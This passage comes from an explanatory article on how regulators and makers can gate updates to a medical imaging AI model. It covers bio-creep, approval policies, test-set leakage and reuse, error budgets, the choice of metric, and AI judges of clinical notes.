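This is the combined rule from drug trials, stated in terms of the models' true performance. With a margin of 5 points on both metrics, a model with 84.5% sensitivity and 90.25% specificity could acceptably replace the pneumothorax model, which has 87% sensitivity and 89% specificity. The replacement would find five fewer of the 200 collapsed lungs but raise about 22 fewer false alarms among the 1,800 normal X-rays, which might be a reasonable exchange.

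Now suppose the next update makes the opposite exchange, losing 2.5 points of specificity and gaining 1.25 points of sensitivity, and that later updates keep alternating:

| Updates accepted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.00% | 89.00% |
| 1 | 84.50% | 90.25% |
| 2 | 85.75% | 87.75% |
| 4 | 84.50% | 86.50% |
| 8 | 82.00% | 84.00% |
| 16 | 77.00% | 79.00% |

Each pair of updates lowers both metrics by 1.25 points, so 16 updates lower both by 10 points. The model now misses 46 of the 200 collapsed lungs instead of 26 and raises 378 false alarms instead of 198, even though each version was an acceptable replacement for the one before. This gradual decline is called bio-creep. The name comes from drug research, where a series of new drugs, each tested only against the most recent one, can become steadily less effective.

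Comparing candidates with the original model would have stopped this series at the second update, because that version is 1.25 points worse than the original on both metrics. But a fixed reference doesn't protect later gains. If the model improves from 87% to 95% sensitivity over two years, a later candidate with 88% still beats the original, so it would pass the gate despite losing almost all of the gain.

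*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China's medical products regulator compares a model retrained on new data with the last registered version. If performance differs significantly, the maker must submit the change for review. Otherwise, it can handle the change internally. Because the reference changes only when a new version is registered, minor changes are not each judged against the one before, which limits bio-creep. But the rule has the same weakness as "no detected harm", because a change can look minor when the test is small. For example, on a test with 200 pneumothoraces, a retrained model might find 8 that the registered version missed but miss 18 that it found. The retrained model would find 10 fewer overall, yet the difference would not be statistically significant (two-sided p = 0.08).

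Zhang and colleagues also mention the option of capping the total loss allowed over a series of releases. If the pneumothorax model could lose at most 5 points of sensitivity in a year, each of twelve monthly updates could lose about 0.4 points. That is less than one X-ray in 200, so the present test set could not detect it.

### Six approval policies

Feng and colleagues compared six policies. In each one, the maker proposes a new model at every time point, and the policy decides whether to approve it:

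| Policy | What the candidate has to beat |
|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing. Every update goes through |
| Reset | The most recently approved version, in a test at the 5% level |
| Baseline | The original version, in a test at the 5% level |
| BAC | Every version approved so far, within an error budget |
| BABR | Every version approved so far, within an error budget that grows after proven improvements |
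| Fixed | No update can pass |

"Beat" here means showing acceptability under the rule above. BAC is named after the error rate it controls, the bad approval count, and BABR after the two it controls, the bad approval and benchmark ratios.

An approval is bad if the new version is an unacceptable replacement for any version approved earlier. This definition includes bio-creep, since a slow decline eventually produces a version that is unacceptable compared with an early one. As long as no bad approvals occur, no metric can fall more than ε below the best value any approved version has reached, a limit that Reset lacks.

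The bad approval count is the expected number of bad approvals among the latest W time points. Write aₜ for the version approved at time t, and a ↛ b for "b is not an acceptable replacement for a". Then, at time T,

BAC = E[ Σ 1{aₛ ↛ aₜ for some s < t} ], summed over t from T − W to T.

1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over many imagined repetitions of the whole process. The policy keeps the formula's value below a chosen limit α. The simulations used an α of 0.2 and a window W of 15 time points.

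To do so, it compares each candidate with the approved versions in order, from oldest to newest, and stops at the first comparison that the candidate fails. Every comparison can use the full error level, αₜ, because a bad candidate can be approved only if it first passes the comparison with the earliest version for which it is an unacceptable replacement, and the chance of that is at most αₜ. A candidate that fails for lack of data can be tested again at the next few time points as more cases arrive, with thresholds adjusted so that the repeated tests do not raise the overall error. All the test cases must date from after the maker proposed the candidate, because the maker might have trained it on any earlier case. A gate that uses the same 2,000 X-rays every month does not meet this condition.

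The levels αₜ of all the tests in the window must add up to no more than α. If the policy spread a budget of 0.2 evenly over 15 time points, it would test each candidate at a level of a little over 1%, compared with 5% under Reset. The level is stricter because the chance of at least one wrong approval grows with the number of tests. If a maker tested twelve candidates a year at the 5% level, and all twelve were just bad enough to deserve rejection, the chance of approving at least one would be 46%. The policy regains budget as old tests leave the window. With an infinite window, it would never regain any and would eventually be almost unable to approve anything.

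BABR is meant for makers and regulators who can tolerate an occasional bad approval as long as the model improves on average. It labels some approved versions as benchmarks. A new benchmark has to be superior to the previous one with no margin, meaning no worse on any metric and better on at least one. Let V be the number of bad approvals in the window, U the number of benchmarks that were not really superior, and B the number of new benchmarks. BABR keeps two ratios below their limits:

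E[V] / E[1 + B] ≤ α

E[U] / E[1 + B] ≤ α′

Each new benchmark raises the denominator and so gives the policy more room to test later candidates. Feng and colleagues did not divide by the number of approvals because a maker could inflate that number, without gaining any benchmarks, by switching back and forth between two models that are acceptable replacements for each other.

### What happened in the simulations

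Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with sensitivity and specificity as the metrics and a margin of 0.05 on both. The longest lasted 200 time points. The appendix of the preprint, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), gives the figures behind the published graphs. Average sensitivity at the end of four of the simulations was as follows:

| Proposed updates | Blind | Reset | Baseline | BAC | BABR | Fixed |
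|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly get worse | no better than chance | 71.5% | 77.9% | 77.8% | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| Improve, then alternately worsen and improve | 71.1% | 80.1% | 74.9% | 79.9% | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| Same model retrained on more data | 95.8% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 95.4% | 57.4% |
| Each one 4 points better | 80.3% | 80.2% | 80.3% | 80.1% | 80.2% | 68.2% |

In the first simulation, the maker proposed the alternating exchanges described above. Reset approved about nine updates on average and lost about 7 points on both metrics. BAC and BABR each approved about one update and lost about 1 point. In the second simulation, Baseline failed. Once the model had improved, almost any update could still beat the poor original, so Baseline approved about 42 updates, good and bad.

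Reset did well in every row except the first, so the argument for BAC and BABR depends on how likely a maker is to keep proposing slightly worse models. Feng and colleagues designed that simulation to produce bio-creep, but they give several reasons why it could also happen in practice. A maker might simplify a model to make it cheaper, or overfit it repeatedly to the same training data. It might also want to change the model often because this makes it harder for competitors to compare their products with it.

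Clinician feedback can also lower sensitivity, because a model trained mostly on flags that clinicians rejected will tend to flag less. If each month's candidate lost 2.5 points of sensitivity and gained 1.25 points of specificity, Reset could keep approving the updates indefinitely. Comparing each candidate with the original model would allow the first two updates but block the third, which would bring the total loss of sensitivity to 7.5 points.

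### What the controls cost

The third simulation most resembles an ordinary retraining loop with clean labels, and Blind, the policy with no gate, did best in it. All the updating policies ended within a point of each other, but the cautious ones took longer to get there. Averaged over the whole run, sensitivity was 92.2% under Blind, 84.0% under Reset and 82.5% under BAC and BABR. Testing updates at all accounted for 8.2 points of the loss, and stricter error control for the other 1.5. A real manufacturer cannot know in advance that its updates will be this good, so the result shows how much sensitivity caution can sacrifice, but it is a poor argument for releasing every update.

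Delay should do the most harm when each update is a large improvement. Feng and colleagues write that the final models under BABR and Reset differed by 4 points on average in the simulation where every proposal was 4 points better than the approved model. Their table shows both ending at 80.2%, with a gap of 1.3 to 1.4 points in the average over the run. The table therefore supports a smaller penalty than the text does, and that penalty is mostly delay.

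The policies also need a steady supply of new labelled cases, at least 200 per time point in most of the simulations. For the pneumothorax model, that would mean paying for independent readings every month. An FDA project page, *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software*, says that a new test dataset for each change may not always be practical. In that project, which began in December 2020, Feng worked with FDA researchers on this and other problems.

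Even with enough data, BAC and BABR limit errors only within a moving window. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating, and they suggest periodic review by human experts. Their simulations also don't cover models whose output changes the outcome they predict, for instance by leading to treatment.

The guarantees also assume that the ranking of models stays much the same over time. In the last simulation, the proposed models were worse than the approved one on average, but performance rose and fell in cycles. When all the models rose and fell together, BAC still made very few bad approvals. When the cycles were out of step, a worse model could look better for a while, and BAC approved some of these. BAC ended at 63% sensitivity, compared with 77% for never updating. Part of that gap depends on where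 in the cycle the simulation stopped, since average sensitivity over the run was only about 2 points lower. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) states more strictly that this kind of error control holds only if the data come from the same distribution throughout, and develops approval methods for populations that change.

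## Whether the held-out test set stays independent

The maker of the pneumothorax model reuses the same 2,000 X-rays every month, which saves the cost of labelling new test cases. This relies on the third premise, that the test cases are still independent of the models tested on them.

A test set is independent of a candidate if nothing about those particular cases influenced how the maker built or chose the candidate. If the cases are also a random sample of the patients the model is meant for, the chance that the measured error rate is wrong by more than ε on *n* cases is at most

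2 × exp(−2ε²n)

With 2,000 X-rays, the measured accuracy is therefore within about 3 percentage points of the true accuracy at least 95% of the time. The formula does not apply to a model that depends on the test cases. A model can become dependent on them through leakage, when information about the test cases gets into training, or through reuse, when earlier test results influence later candidates.

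### Test cases that get into training

Software can easily find exact copies of a test image in the training data, but it can miss other images of the same patient. Someone with a chest drain may have an X-ray every day for a week. If Monday's X-ray is in the test set and Tuesday's comes back as clinician feedback, the candidate model trains on the same ribs, drain and collapsed lung that it will later be tested on.

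In an update loop, this kind of leakage favours the candidate, because it has trained on more feedback than the deployed model. Suppose 20 of the 200 test patients with a pneumothorax return for another X-ray, and the candidate then detects the pneumothorax in all 20 in the test. Without the leak, it would have detected 87% of them, or 17.4 on average. The difference adds 1.3 points to its measured sensitivity, enough to pass a gate that accepts any gain, even though the candidate is no better on new patients.

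Similarities between scans or between notes can also make the test set less independent. A CT scan consists of many slices, and neighbouring slices look almost identical, so a random split of slices puts near-copies in both the training and test sets. X-rays from one session can share the same positioning, exposure and equipment. Doctors often copy yesterday's note into today's, so a model tested on today's note may have trained on most of its text.

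Test labels can also leak before training starts. *Measuring bias when using cross-validation in radiomics* examined models that use numerical features extracted from medical images. Researchers often discard the less useful features before training. If they do this before splitting the data, the test labels influence which features the model uses. Across ten public datasets, this mistake inflated AUC by up to 0.15.

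Language models add a source of leakage that a hospital can't control. A developer may build a clinical assistant on a general model trained on web text that may include published exam questions and benchmark cases with their answers. Splitting the hospital's own data into training and test sets doesn't prevent this, and the developer often can't inspect the general model's training data. Unpublished cases are safer, especially if they were recorded after the general model's training data ends.

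For the pneumothorax model, the maker can prevent most leakage by assigning whole patients to the test set before doing anything else with the data. It also has to keep a list of those patients, so that feedback on their later X-rays never enters training. *Automated Malaria Ring Form Classification in Blood Smear Images* follows the right order for a single model. It set aside 10% of the images before cross-validation and tested the finished model on them once. A monthly gate can also set aside its test data first, but it can't limit itself to one test because it has to check a new update each month.

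### What test results give away

Raykar and Saha (2015), in *Data Split Strategies for Evolving Predictive Models*, note that the textbook division of data reserves the test set for a final assessment. A model that changes every month has no final assessment. Each result can affect what the maker tries next:

fₜ = A(f₁, R₁, …, fₜ₋₁, Rₜ₋₁)

Here fₜ is the candidate at step t, R is the result reported for each earlier candidate, and A is the procedure the maker follows. Suppose the maker sharpens the images in March, the candidate passes, and in April the maker sharpens them further. If the March candidate passed because sharpening happened to suit these 200 pneumothoraces, the April candidate will probably suit them even better. This can happen without anyone looking at a test image or trying to cheat. An automatic search that builds on whatever passes would fit the test set in the same way,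 but faster.

Blum and Hardt (2015) show in *The Ladder* how much overall scores can reveal, using an attack that needs no medical knowledge or real model. The attacker guesses all the test answers at random many times, sees the score for each set of guesses, keeps the sets that scored at least 50%, and takes a majority vote on each case. On average, the kept sets agree with the true answers slightly more often than chance, and voting adds up these small advantages. With 200 yes-or-no cases and 200 sets of guesses, the vote would typically score about 71% on the test, but still 50% on new cases.

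Developers can get a similar result by accident. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records, each with 10,000 variables. The labels were random, so no model could truly exceed 50% accuracy. The analyst kept the variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a model from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The model scored over 63% on the held-out records. The analyst had used those records only to check individual variables, which many developers would regard as good practice.

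Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk (2018), in *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms*, simulated the same problem with medical testing in mind. Their algorithms overfitted the test set even when the developer received only one overall performance figure from each test.

### Counting the possible candidates

One way to keep the test valid is to correct for every candidate that the maker might have tested. The number of such candidates depends on how much the maker learns from each result. If the gate reports only pass or fail, the first eleven candidates can produce 2,048 different sequences of results, each of which could lead to a different twelfth candidate. If it reports how many of the 200 pneumothoraces each candidate found, there are about 2 × 10²⁵ possible sequences.

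With pass-or-fail results, the maker could test 2ᵀ − 1 different candidates over T rounds, or 4,095 over twelve. It can be sure of at most a 5% chance of any false approval by dividing the 5% among all of them, which is called a Bonferroni correction. In the previous section's example, the candidate and the deployed model disagreed on 26 pneumothoraces. With the same number of disagreements, the candidate would need the following results:

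| How the maker uses the test set | Level for each test | Disagreements the candidate must get right | Pneumothoraces found, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, tested once | 5% | 18 of 26 | 184 |
| Twelve candidates, all fixed in advance | 0.42% | 21 of 26 | 190 |
| Twelve candidates, each chosen after seeing earlier passes and fails | 0.0012% | 24 of 26 | 196 |

The requirement in the last row protects against the worst case, in which the maker uses every result as effectively as possible to fit the test set. But requiring 196 would block nearly every real improvement to a model that now finds 174.

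A maker that never changes its retraining method is closer to the second row but may not fit it entirely. If a candidate passes the test, radiologists respond to its flags the following month. Their responses become training data, so the test result can affect the next candidate even if no engineer sees it.

### Coarser scores and added noise

Blum and Hardt designed their Ladder for competitions on Kaggle, a platform where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. It reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set step:

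1. Calculate the candidate's score on the test set.
2. If it beats the best reported score by more than the step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and report it as the new best.
3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

With a step of one point, a pneumothorax candidate that finds 176 cases (88%) gets back the old score of 87%, while one that finds 178 gets 89%. Starting from 87%, the maker can see at most a dozen or so new scores, however many candidates it tests. The Ladder's worst-case error therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, while the error from reporting near-exact scores can grow with the square root of that number.

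In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, scores reported the usual way quickly became misleading, while the Ladder's stayed close to the true values. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real photo-quality competition, the Ladder barely changed the top of the rankings, so it did little harm to honest entrants. However, this competition had shown little overfitting even without it.

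The Ladder's guarantee is much weaker for a clinical test set. With 200 pneumothoraces and twelve candidates, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees only that the reported sensitivity is within about 50 percentage points of the true value. The Ladder also assumes a single stream of submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts an entrant uses. Several teams or automatic searches sharing one hospital test set would cause the same problem if each had its own Ladder.

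A Ladder is meant to keep the best reported score accurate, but it does not limit how often a worse model gets through, so it isn't a complete release rule either. One version requires an improvement of about one standard error of the difference between models, which means a candidate for the pneumothorax model would have to find about 180 cases to pass. Blum and Hardt compare this requirement to a significance test at roughly the 15% level and call it a heuristic because it does not correct for repeated testing.

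Dwork and colleagues add random noise instead. Their method, Thresholdout, holds the test set and answers questions about a model's score as follows:

1. Compare the model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out data.
2. If the gap is below a threshold, with some noise added, report the training score. The developer learns only that the two scores are close.
3. If the gap is larger, report the held-out score with noise added, and deduct one from a fixed budget.
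4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The noise hides the influence of any single test case. This idea comes from differential privacy, which protects individuals' records in published statistics. On the random data described above, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% result. When 20 of the variables were truly predictive, the analyst still found a good model.

Large image models often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the gap in step 1 could exceed the threshold every time and quickly exhaust the budget. The theory allows any other estimate in place of the training score, so a maker could use the score on its tuning data. The required sample size is a bigger obstacle. For twelve candidates, a budget of one, and answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, the published theorem requires about 4 million held-out cases. Dwork and colleagues used less noise in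 their experiments than the proof requires, so the full guarantee doesn't apply to their good results.

Gossmann and colleagues adapted Thresholdout to AUC, first in the 2018 simulations and then in a fuller study in 2021. The code for the 2021 study, *ThresholdoutAUC* from the FDA research division DIDSR, trains five types of model through 30 rounds of test-set reuse and includes an experiment on detecting brain bleeds in head CT scans. The method substantially reduced overfitting in the conditions tested but made the reported AUC slightly less certain. This suggests that adding noise can help even with far fewer test cases than the theorem requires, but the maker would still have no proven limit on false approvals.

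### Pass or fail, with a recycled error budget

*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) presents a rule for releasing updates that is designed for the smaller test sets common in medicine. Four of the six authors worked at the FDA. The rule reveals only whether a candidate update is approved, and it limits the chance of approving even one unacceptable update over the whole series.

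The method uses the error budget more efficiently by recycling it. Suppose a maker plans two tests with a total budget of 5%. The second candidate may depend on whether the first passes or fails, so there are three possible candidates to account for. A Bonferroni correction gives each 1.67%. With recycling, if the first candidate passes, its share moves to the next test, which then runs at 3.33%. This is safe because the budget limits the chance of making at least one false approval across the series. A correct first approval uses up none of that chance. If the first approval was false, the series has already failed, and a second false approval doesn't change that.

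Two further versions use the fact that successive candidates tend to be similar. One accounts for the correlation between candidates in a run of failures. The other requires the maker to write down an exact updating plan in advance. The gate evaluates the models this plan would have produced, but never releases the models or their results. The real candidates need less correction if they stay close to the planned ones.

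In the first simulation, the starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer had 100 test cases and 50 attempts to update the model. It adjusted the weight given to an irrelevant variable and, if the change passed, pushed the weight further in the same direction. The naive gate tested each candidate at the 10% significance level without correcting for repeated testing. It approved at least one worse model in 75% of 400 runs. By the end, the updates it approved appeared to have raised the AUC by at least 0.02, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. The corrected procedures all kept the chance of a false approval to 10%.

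This was a severe test, because the developer was trying to overfit and had no good updates to offer. It also doesn't show how much of the damage came from learning about the test cases, because fifty uncorrected tests would produce many false approvals even if the developer ignored every result. But the naive gate was stricter than one that accepts any gain, so the simple gate in the pneumothorax example would probably have done worse.

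The second simulation measured how many good updates the corrections would block. The developer kept refitting a model on new data, and had 800 test cases and 15 attempts. The developer submitted a candidate only when its estimated chance of passing was at least 50%.

| Procedure | Average number of updates approved |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni correction | 2 |
| Recycled budget | 4.5 |
| Recycled budget, allowing for similar candidates | 5 |
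| Recycled budget, with an updating plan written in advance | 5.5 |

The final model's AUC averaged 0.80 with the best procedure and 0.75 with Bonferroni. Recycling alone accounted for most of the extra approvals and is the simplest of the three improvements to implement.

Feng and colleagues then used intensive-care records to predict episodes of low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead. They trained the first model on 40 admissions, added one admission at a time, and tested up to 15 updates on the same 500 admissions. To pass, an update had to improve AUC and keep its average predicted risk within 5 percentage points of the observed rate. Across 40 runs, the procedures ranked in the same order as before, but the differences between them were smaller because the model improved quickly at first and then more slowly.

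The pneumothorax model is already at 87% sensitivity, so it has less room to improve than a model trained on 40 admissions, and a typical monthly gain might be a point or less. Recycling would help less there, because budget can be recycled only after an update passes the gate, and small gains are less likely to pass.

### Why reuse often does less harm

Heavily reused test sets have often remained more reliable than worst-case theory suggests. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 Kaggle competitions, in which entrants tested repeatedly against a public set and were then ranked once on separate data. It compared the public and final rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

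Researchers have also built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used collections of labelled images. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) report in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that models generally scored lower on the new images, but that the models that did better on the old test sets also did better on the new ones. The drop therefore seems to have come mostly from differences between the old and new images. If reuse had been the main cause, later models should have lost more of their advantage, because their developers had had longer to adapt to the old tests.

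Mania and colleagues attribute this partly to the models' similarity. They compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Similar models' scores tend to be too high or too low together, so testing many of them gives fewer separate chances of a misleadingly high score. In the pneumothorax example, the deployed model and the candidate are both right or both wrong on 87% of positive cases, compared with 78% expected by chance.

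The effect can be large. Suppose twelve candidates are all exactly as good as the deployed model, and each one's measured difference from it has a standard error of 2.5 points. If their chance errors were independent, the top scorer would appear about 4 points better than the deployed model on average. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, it would appear about 2 points better.

Blum and Hardt suggest another reason. If developers use a test set only to check whether their latest model scores well above the previous best, they are in effect following the Ladder algorithm, so they ignore most of the small fluctuations that could mislead them.

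But these results come from much larger test sets. ImageNet's has 50,000 images, which by the standard formula is enough to measure more than 250,000 fixed models to within one point. With 200 pneumothoraces, the 95% interval for a single model's sensitivity extends nearly 5 points either way. Kaggle entrants also have a reason not to chase small gains on the public set, because they know their models will face a final test on unseen data. Clinical developers don't have this reason unless someone creates such a test. *train test split* (2025), a blog post that simulates benchmark overfitting, argues that real overestimation is probably much worse than in its simulation, because researchers search unsystematically and leave out negative results.

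Judging by the evidence from competitions, a dozen monthly updates made in good faith are unlikely to make a test set of 2,000 X-rays unreliable. For the pneumothorax model, chance error is probably a larger problem than reuse in the first year. Reusing the test set becomes more dangerous when software tries hundreds of variations a month, or when engineers study individual test errors and fix them one by one.

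### A sealed set, fresh cases or a budget of looks

A sealed test set gives the clearest evidence because nobody uses it to choose or revise candidates, but it can do this only once. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a sealed set stops being independent when its results start to guide revisions. If a maker opens the set, sees a candidate fail and tries again, the set has become tuning data. The individual cases must stay sealed too. After a failure, engineers will want to look at the missed pneumothoraces, where they would learn far more than from the overall result, but they should study errors on the tuning data instead.

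Fresh cases solve the reuse problem if the maker replaces the whole set before each test and no test patient has appeared in training. For the pneumothorax model, this would take about 68 hours of independent reading every month, at the rate assumed earlier. It would also keep the test set current as patients and equipment change. After each test, the maker can use the old cases for training, which gets some further use out of the readings.

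Replacing one-twelfth of the test set each month would take about six hours, but it would add only 17 new pneumothoraces, and the other 183 would have been used before. Abou Mrad and colleagues say that rotating cases is not enough by itself to preserve independence. The maker also has to run both the candidate and the deployed model on the updated set, whatever share of it is new. If it compares the candidate's score on new cases with the deployed model's score on old ones, the candidate may score higher only because the new X-rays are easier.

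The third option is to limit how often the maker uses the test set. Before the first test, the maker fixes the number of uses, what each result will reveal, and the total chance of a false approval it will accept. It then has to log every use, including failed candidates and informal checks. If the maker tests four candidates a year instead of twelve, the worst-case correction covers 15 possible candidates instead of 4,095. With 26 disagreements, a candidate would then have to be right on 21 of them instead of 24. The maker can still retrain every month and use its tuning data to decide which candidate to test.

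For a model like this one, the most practical arrangement is probably to combine quarterly and annual tests. The gate could test one candidate each quarter, report only pass or fail, and recycle its error budget. Once a year, the maker could open a separate sealed set, compare the current model with the one from a year earlier, and then move those cases into the training data. The annual comparison would take another 68 hours of reading. With 200 pneumothoraces, it could miss a loss of a few points but would probably catch a loss of 10 points. A year of adapting to the quarterly test set could not have inflated the result.

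## Which metric the gate should use

The fourth premise is that the metric tracks clinical value. A real gain in the metric can still make no difference to patients. Each of the common metrics leaves some aspect of performance unmeasured, so a gate that relies on one metric can release a model that has got worse in that aspect.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and specificity

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a model gets right. The deployed pneumothorax model classifies 1,776 of the 2,000 test X-rays correctly (88.8%). Software that never flagged anything would be right about all 1,800 normal X-rays and score 90%, so a gate that accepted any gain in accuracy would let it replace the deployed model. If only 1% of X-rays showed a pneumothorax, the same useless software would score 99%.

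Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem by measuring positive and negative cases separately, but they don't show how harmful each kind of error is. Suppose a candidate finds 180 of the 200 pneumothoraces instead of 174, and raises 288 false alarms instead of 198. Its sensitivity is 3 points higher and its specificity 5 points lower. On this test set, it raises 15 extra false alarms for each extra pneumothorax it finds, which a hospital might accept. Where 1% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, the same changes in sensitivity and specificity would mean 165 extra false alarms for each extra pneumothorax found.

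### How AUC can rise while decisions get worse

AUC covers all possible thresholds, but a clinic normally uses one. Here are the test results of the deployed model and another candidate, with the X-rays grouped by score. Both models flag the two highest-scoring groups and clear the rest.

| Score | Deployed: pneumothorax | Deployed: normal | Candidate: pneumothorax | Candidate: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
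| Highest (flagged) | 90 | 60 | 140 | 20 |
| High (flagged) | 84 | 138 | 28 | 196 |
| Low (cleared) | 10 | 402 | 28 | 384 |
| Lowest (cleared) | 16 | 1,200 | 4 | 1,200 |

If two X-rays in the same group count as a tie, worth half a point, the AUC rises from 0.90 to 0.94. But at the threshold the clinic uses, the candidate performs worse, finding 168 pneumothoraces instead of 174 and raising 216 false alarms instead of 198.

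The AUC rose because the candidate is better at ranking X-rays within the flagged group and within the cleared group. A radiologist who sees only whether an X-ray was flagged doesn't benefit from either improvement. Lowering the threshold to include the third group would catch 196 pneumothoraces but would also cause 600 false alarms.

### Calibration

Some models show clinicians a predicted risk, and others raise a flag when the risk passes a set level. In both cases, the model has to predict risks accurately as well as rank patients correctly.

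Suppose the clinic wants a flag whenever the risk of pneumothorax is at least 10%. If the candidate in the table is well calibrated, it gives the second group a risk of about 13% and the third group about 7%, so it flags the right groups. If the next retraining doubles the predicted odds for every X-ray, the ranking doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.94. But the third group's predicted risk rises to about 13%, so the software flags those X-rays too, and false alarms rise from 216 to 600. Retraining can easily shift risks this way because the share of positive cases in the training data changes from month to month.

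The simplest check compares the average predicted risk with the observed rate of disease. The gate that Feng, Pennello and colleagues used for predicting low blood pressure allowed a gap of 5 percentage points. That gap would be much too large for a rare condition. If 1% of patients had a pneumothorax, a model that predicted 6% on average would pass even though its average prediction was six times too high. The average can also be right while the risks near the threshold are wrong, so it is safer to compare predicted and observed rates among patients just above and just below the threshold.

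The maker chose the test set so that 10% of its X-rays show a pneumothorax, to provide enough cases for testing. A model that is well calibrated on this set will overstate the risk in a hospital where the true rate is 1%, unless the maker adjusts for the difference.

### Net benefit

Net benefit puts both kinds of error into one figure, using an exchange rate between them:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

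TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false alarms, and n the number of patients. The threshold probability, p, is the lowest risk at which a clinician would want a flag, and it determines how much a false alarm counts relative to a true positive. Suppose p is 10%. Among ten patients who each have a 10% risk, about one has the disease and nine do not. A clinician who is only just willing to flag all ten accepts nine false alarms to find one case, so each false alarm counts one-ninth as much as a true positive.

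With p at 10%, the two models in the table compare as follows:

Deployed: (174 − 198/9) / 2,000 = 0.076

Candidate: (168 − 216/9) / 2,000 = 0.072

Switching to the candidate would be equivalent to finding eight fewer pneumothoraces in every 2,000 X-rays, with no change in false alarms. The software that never flags anything had the highest accuracy, but its net benefit is zero.

The answer depends on what the model is for. If the flag interrupts a doctor, the hospital may want it only when the risk is at least 50%. Both models would then flag only their highest-risk group, and the net benefit would be 0.015 for the deployed model and 0.060 for the candidate. So the candidate's higher AUC did reflect a real improvement, but for a different use. The maker has to choose p based on how clinicians use the model, before seeing the scores.

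Net benefit also depends on how common the disease is. In 10,000 X-rays of which 1% show a pneumothorax, the deployed model would find 87 cases and raise 1,089 false alarms, or 12.5 for each case found. That is more than the nine clinicians were willing to accept, so the model's net benefit would be negative and the hospital would be better off without its flags. A maker should therefore calculate net benefit using the disease rate in the clinic, not the rate in an enriched test set.

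The measure still counts every missed pneumothorax equally, even though a large one can kill within minutes and a thin rim of air may heal without treatment. If clinicians disagree about the exchange rate, the maker can report the result for a range of values.

### Deciding the trade-offs in advance

The candidate in the table has a higher AUC, lower sensitivity, slightly lower specificity, and a net benefit that is lower at one threshold and higher at another. Anyone who chose the metric after seeing these results could justify either releasing or rejecting the candidate.

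The maker therefore needs to write down how the metrics combine before it tests anything. For the pneumothorax model, a sensible rule might require sensitivity within the non-inferiority margin, predicted risks close to the observed rates on both sides of the threshold, and a higher net benefit at 10%. A candidate that fails any of these is rejected. The rule should apply to the model together with its threshold, since moving the threshold changes sensitivity and net benefit, though not calibration. Scores for separate patient groups need their own limits.

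A single metric can hide large losses. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which a new prompt for a clinical language model cut unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points, according to an AI judge. The same prompt cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A judge from another model family measured a safety gain of only 13.1 points.

### Scoring text with no single right answer

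These metrics all require each case to have a right answer. A clinical note or a reply to a patient's question can be right in many ways, so comparing a model's wording with one reference text is a poor test of whether a doctor could rely on the model. Clinicians can read and judge the text, but not as fast as software writes it. One company's product alone drafts notes for more than a million patient visits a week.

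Developers therefore often use an AI judge, usually a language model that reads the text and checks it against a rubric, a list of written criteria. In the simplest version, the score is

Score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 if the text meets criterion i and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the weight of that criterion.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate of this kind at Canvas Medical, whose AI scribe, Hyperscribe, turns recordings of visits into entries in the patient's record. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 rubrics for 823 cases, and the company scored ten notes per case for each of seven versions of the scribe. The median score rose from 84% to about 95%, mostly in one step when the company moved to newer underlying language models.

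The fourth version had a slightly lower median score than the first (83.3% against 84.0%), but its 25th-percentile score was higher (58.5% against 54.2%). A gate based on the median would therefore have rejected a version that a gate based on the 25th percentile would have accepted. For patient safety, the worst notes probably matter more than the typical one. Clinicians also reported faults in the recording controls during live use, which the rubrics could not detect.

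The case for judges is strong. They are cheap. Shah and colleagues put the cost of a rubric at about $29.50 when a clinician wrote it and $0.02 when a language model did. Judges are also fairly consistent. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran eight judge designs three times each and got the same verdict on the same note 93.2% of the time. *Artificial Authority*, a review of judges in healthcare, also describes a judge that caught subtle errors human reviewers had overlooked, such as drugs that are not asthma treatments in an answer about asthma.

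Agreement with clinicians can be high too. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* compared a judge with physicians on 1,285 exchanges between surgical patients and a Mayo Clinic assistant, and the two agreed on 93.1%. In a simpler analysis of whether each answer was correct, the judge's sensitivity was 94.6% and its specificity 90.2%. If "positive" meant a correct answer, as seems likely, the judge passed about one in ten incorrect answers. However, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* warns that agreement may vary with the task, the model, the prompt and the criteria.

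### What agreement hides

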